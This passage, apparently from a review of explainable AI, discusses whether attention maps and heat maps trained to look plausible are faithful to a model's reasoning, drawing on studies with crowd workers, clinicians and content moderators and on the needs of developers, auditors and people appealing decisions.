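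Zhong and colleagues suspect that the long rationales are the cause, because they contain redundant words. In "dissatisfaction over", the word "over" may be unnecessary for the prediction, but the target gives both words the same weight. This can only be part of the cause. If a five-word rationale includes the most influential word, a map that reproduces the rationale will lead to that word within five probes. An average of 17 suggests that the most influential word often lay outside the rationale, or that attention missed the rationale in new sentences. Mixing in the BiLSTM may also contribute. Where several words would each support the prediction, which one is most influential may be almost arbitrary.

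Zhong and colleagues give no probe count for untrained attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether the loss made attention there more or less faithful. Either way, people preferred a map that was a poor guide to the word the model depended on most, and this problem did not show up in their preference or in the gain in accuracy.

### A sensible map for a wrong answer

In the comparison by Strout and colleagues, crowd workers saw two copies of a film review, each with three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. They preferred the highlights from the model trained on rationales for 43.5 percent of 166 reviews and those from ordinary attention for 20.5 percent, and rated the two equal for the rest. They also preferred ordinary attention to random sentences, by 57.2 to 15.7 percent, so they found attention informative even without supervision.

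The workers saw only reviews that both models had classified correctly. Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both models got wrong and noticed a difference. The supervised model highlighted sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. There were too few such reviews for a firm conclusion, but the pattern matters to anyone who uses the map to decide whether to trust a prediction. By Bayes' rule, a sensible-looking map changes the odds that the prediction is right as follows:

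$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{sensible})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{sensible})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{sensible}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{sensible}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a classifier is right about 80 reviews out of 100. These counts are invented:

| Attention | Sensible maps among 80 right predictions | Sensible maps among 20 wrong predictions | Share of sensible maps with a right prediction |
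|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Trained to look right | 76 | 18 | 81% |

More of the trained maps are sensible, 94 compared with 65. But a sensible map is now almost no help in judging whether the prediction is right, since 80 percent of all predictions are right anyway.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* calls plausible explanations of wrong decisions misleading. It recommends that designers aim for a correlation between plausibility and the quality of the decision, rather than for plausibility itself. This would help users catch errors, but it would not guarantee faithfulness, since Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights also has that correlation.

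### What happens when people use the maps

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether heat maps help people predict when a model will be right. They define justified positive trust as the share of the model's correct predictions that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust as the share of its errors that the participant expected to be errors. Someone who always trusts the model scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. Their measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of the two, so an explanation doesn't score higher just because it makes people trust every prediction more.

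In one study, 180 participants without a background in computer vision were randomly assigned to nine groups. All the groups first saw bird photographs with a classifier's predictions. Five groups also saw heat maps, each from a different method. Three saw other kinds of explanation, such as the importance of a named concept or a counterfactual image, which shows a change that would alter the prediction. The ninth group saw no explanations. In the test that followed, the heat-map groups did not differ significantly from the ninth group in trust or reliance. The groups that saw concept importance or counterfactual images did significantly better than the heat-map groups.

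In a second task, participants saw predictions and explanations from three networks and rated how reliable each network was. The heat maps again helped no more than having no explanation. Participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment tested maps from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, not attention weights. Its classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer. Akula and Zhu assumed, based on earlier studies, that such maps are faithful. With about 20 people per group, they could have missed a modest benefit. If their assumption is right, though, the result supports the user-centred side of the argument, because faithful maps were of little use to the people who saw them.

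In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues used attention weights from the last layer of the transformer XLNet to highlight words in research articles. Five medical experts each sorted 200 articles by study design and rated how helpful they found the highlights. Average ratings ranged from 1.57 to 2.58 out of 5 across the displays and article types compared, while the experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4. They found shaded words more helpful than bars under the words, although bars show the weights more precisely, so the ratings partly reflect the display. The study did not show whether the highlights improved anyone's decisions.

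Such ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who express scepticism about a system's advice but still rely on it. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 that measured it directly. But of the six that tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, only two found that they did. Both used similar cases or contrasting arguments instead of plain heat maps.

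In one of that review's more reliable studies, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. Most of the evidence in the review concerns gradient-based maps, and Ud Din and colleagues count only two uses of attention maps. They rate about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

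Agreement with expert knowledge can still help. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a case in which the model correctly recognised Noonan syndrome from a photograph. The map emphasised the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the condition. Participants who saw explanations improved their diagnosis more and were more confident than those who saw only the prediction. This evidence comes from a single picture, chosen because the difference between the groups was large.

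Poor agreement can also make a map useless in practice. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, one surgeon objected that the heat map highlighted obvious anatomical boundaries more than the neighbouring areas where surgery is most dangerous. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) reached high accuracy with an attention-based model for muscle disease, but in an evaluation with seven radiologists, its maps lacked anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. The researchers still don't consider overlap with experts' marks sufficient, because an explanation must also reflect how the model makes its decisions.

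The clearest benefit from plausible highlights comes from an experiment that used human annotations instead of a model's output. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional Snapchat moderators to judge posts, some with tags on the words that broke the rules. The tags saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, while a general description of the rule saved no time. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts that the researchers had deliberately given wrong explanations. The moderators knew the policy and could check each tag against the post, so the tags could help without revealing anything about a classifier's reasoning.

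### What different users need

A developer debugging a classifier needs explanations that are faithful, even if people would disagree with them. Developers notice a shortcut when the map shows an absurd reason for a decision. An explanation loss is risky here because it can hide the shortcut without removing it. Since developers usually inspect many maps, they can tolerate some inaccurate ones. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, for example by asking whether a method is reliable enough for a particular model and task.

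An auditor also needs faithfulness, but has to account for the developer wanting to pass the audit. If the audit measures overlap with human marks, the developer can pass by adding an explanation loss. The auditor would learn more by changing the input, for instance by replacing one group's name with another's, and checking whether the decision changes.

Someone appealing a decision needs a faithful map for that particular decision, and a method that is faithful on average may still get it wrong. Suppose a platform removes a post and the map highlights an insult, but the classifier reacted mainly to the word "Muslims". The post's author would dispute the meaning of the insult and miss the stronger ground for appeal. Comprehensiveness matters more than sufficiency in this case, because the author needs to know everything that counted against the post. The author must also be able to understand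 the explanation, but need not find the reason convincing, since an unconvincing reason may help the appeal.

A moderator or clinician who makes the final decision can benefit from unfaithful highlights, as long as they point to evidence worth checking. To help that person catch errors, the highlights must also look less convincing when the prediction is wrong. Designers can test this only with user studies that include wrong predictions.

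Researchers may also use a classifier to learn about the data, such as which words in discharge summaries predict a disease. Attention trained on doctors' marks would mostly show what the doctors already knew. An explanation that is faithful to one model is not enough either, because an equally accurate model may use other words. The highlighted words should predict the disease in new patients without the rest of the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a similar test when they gave an LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network.
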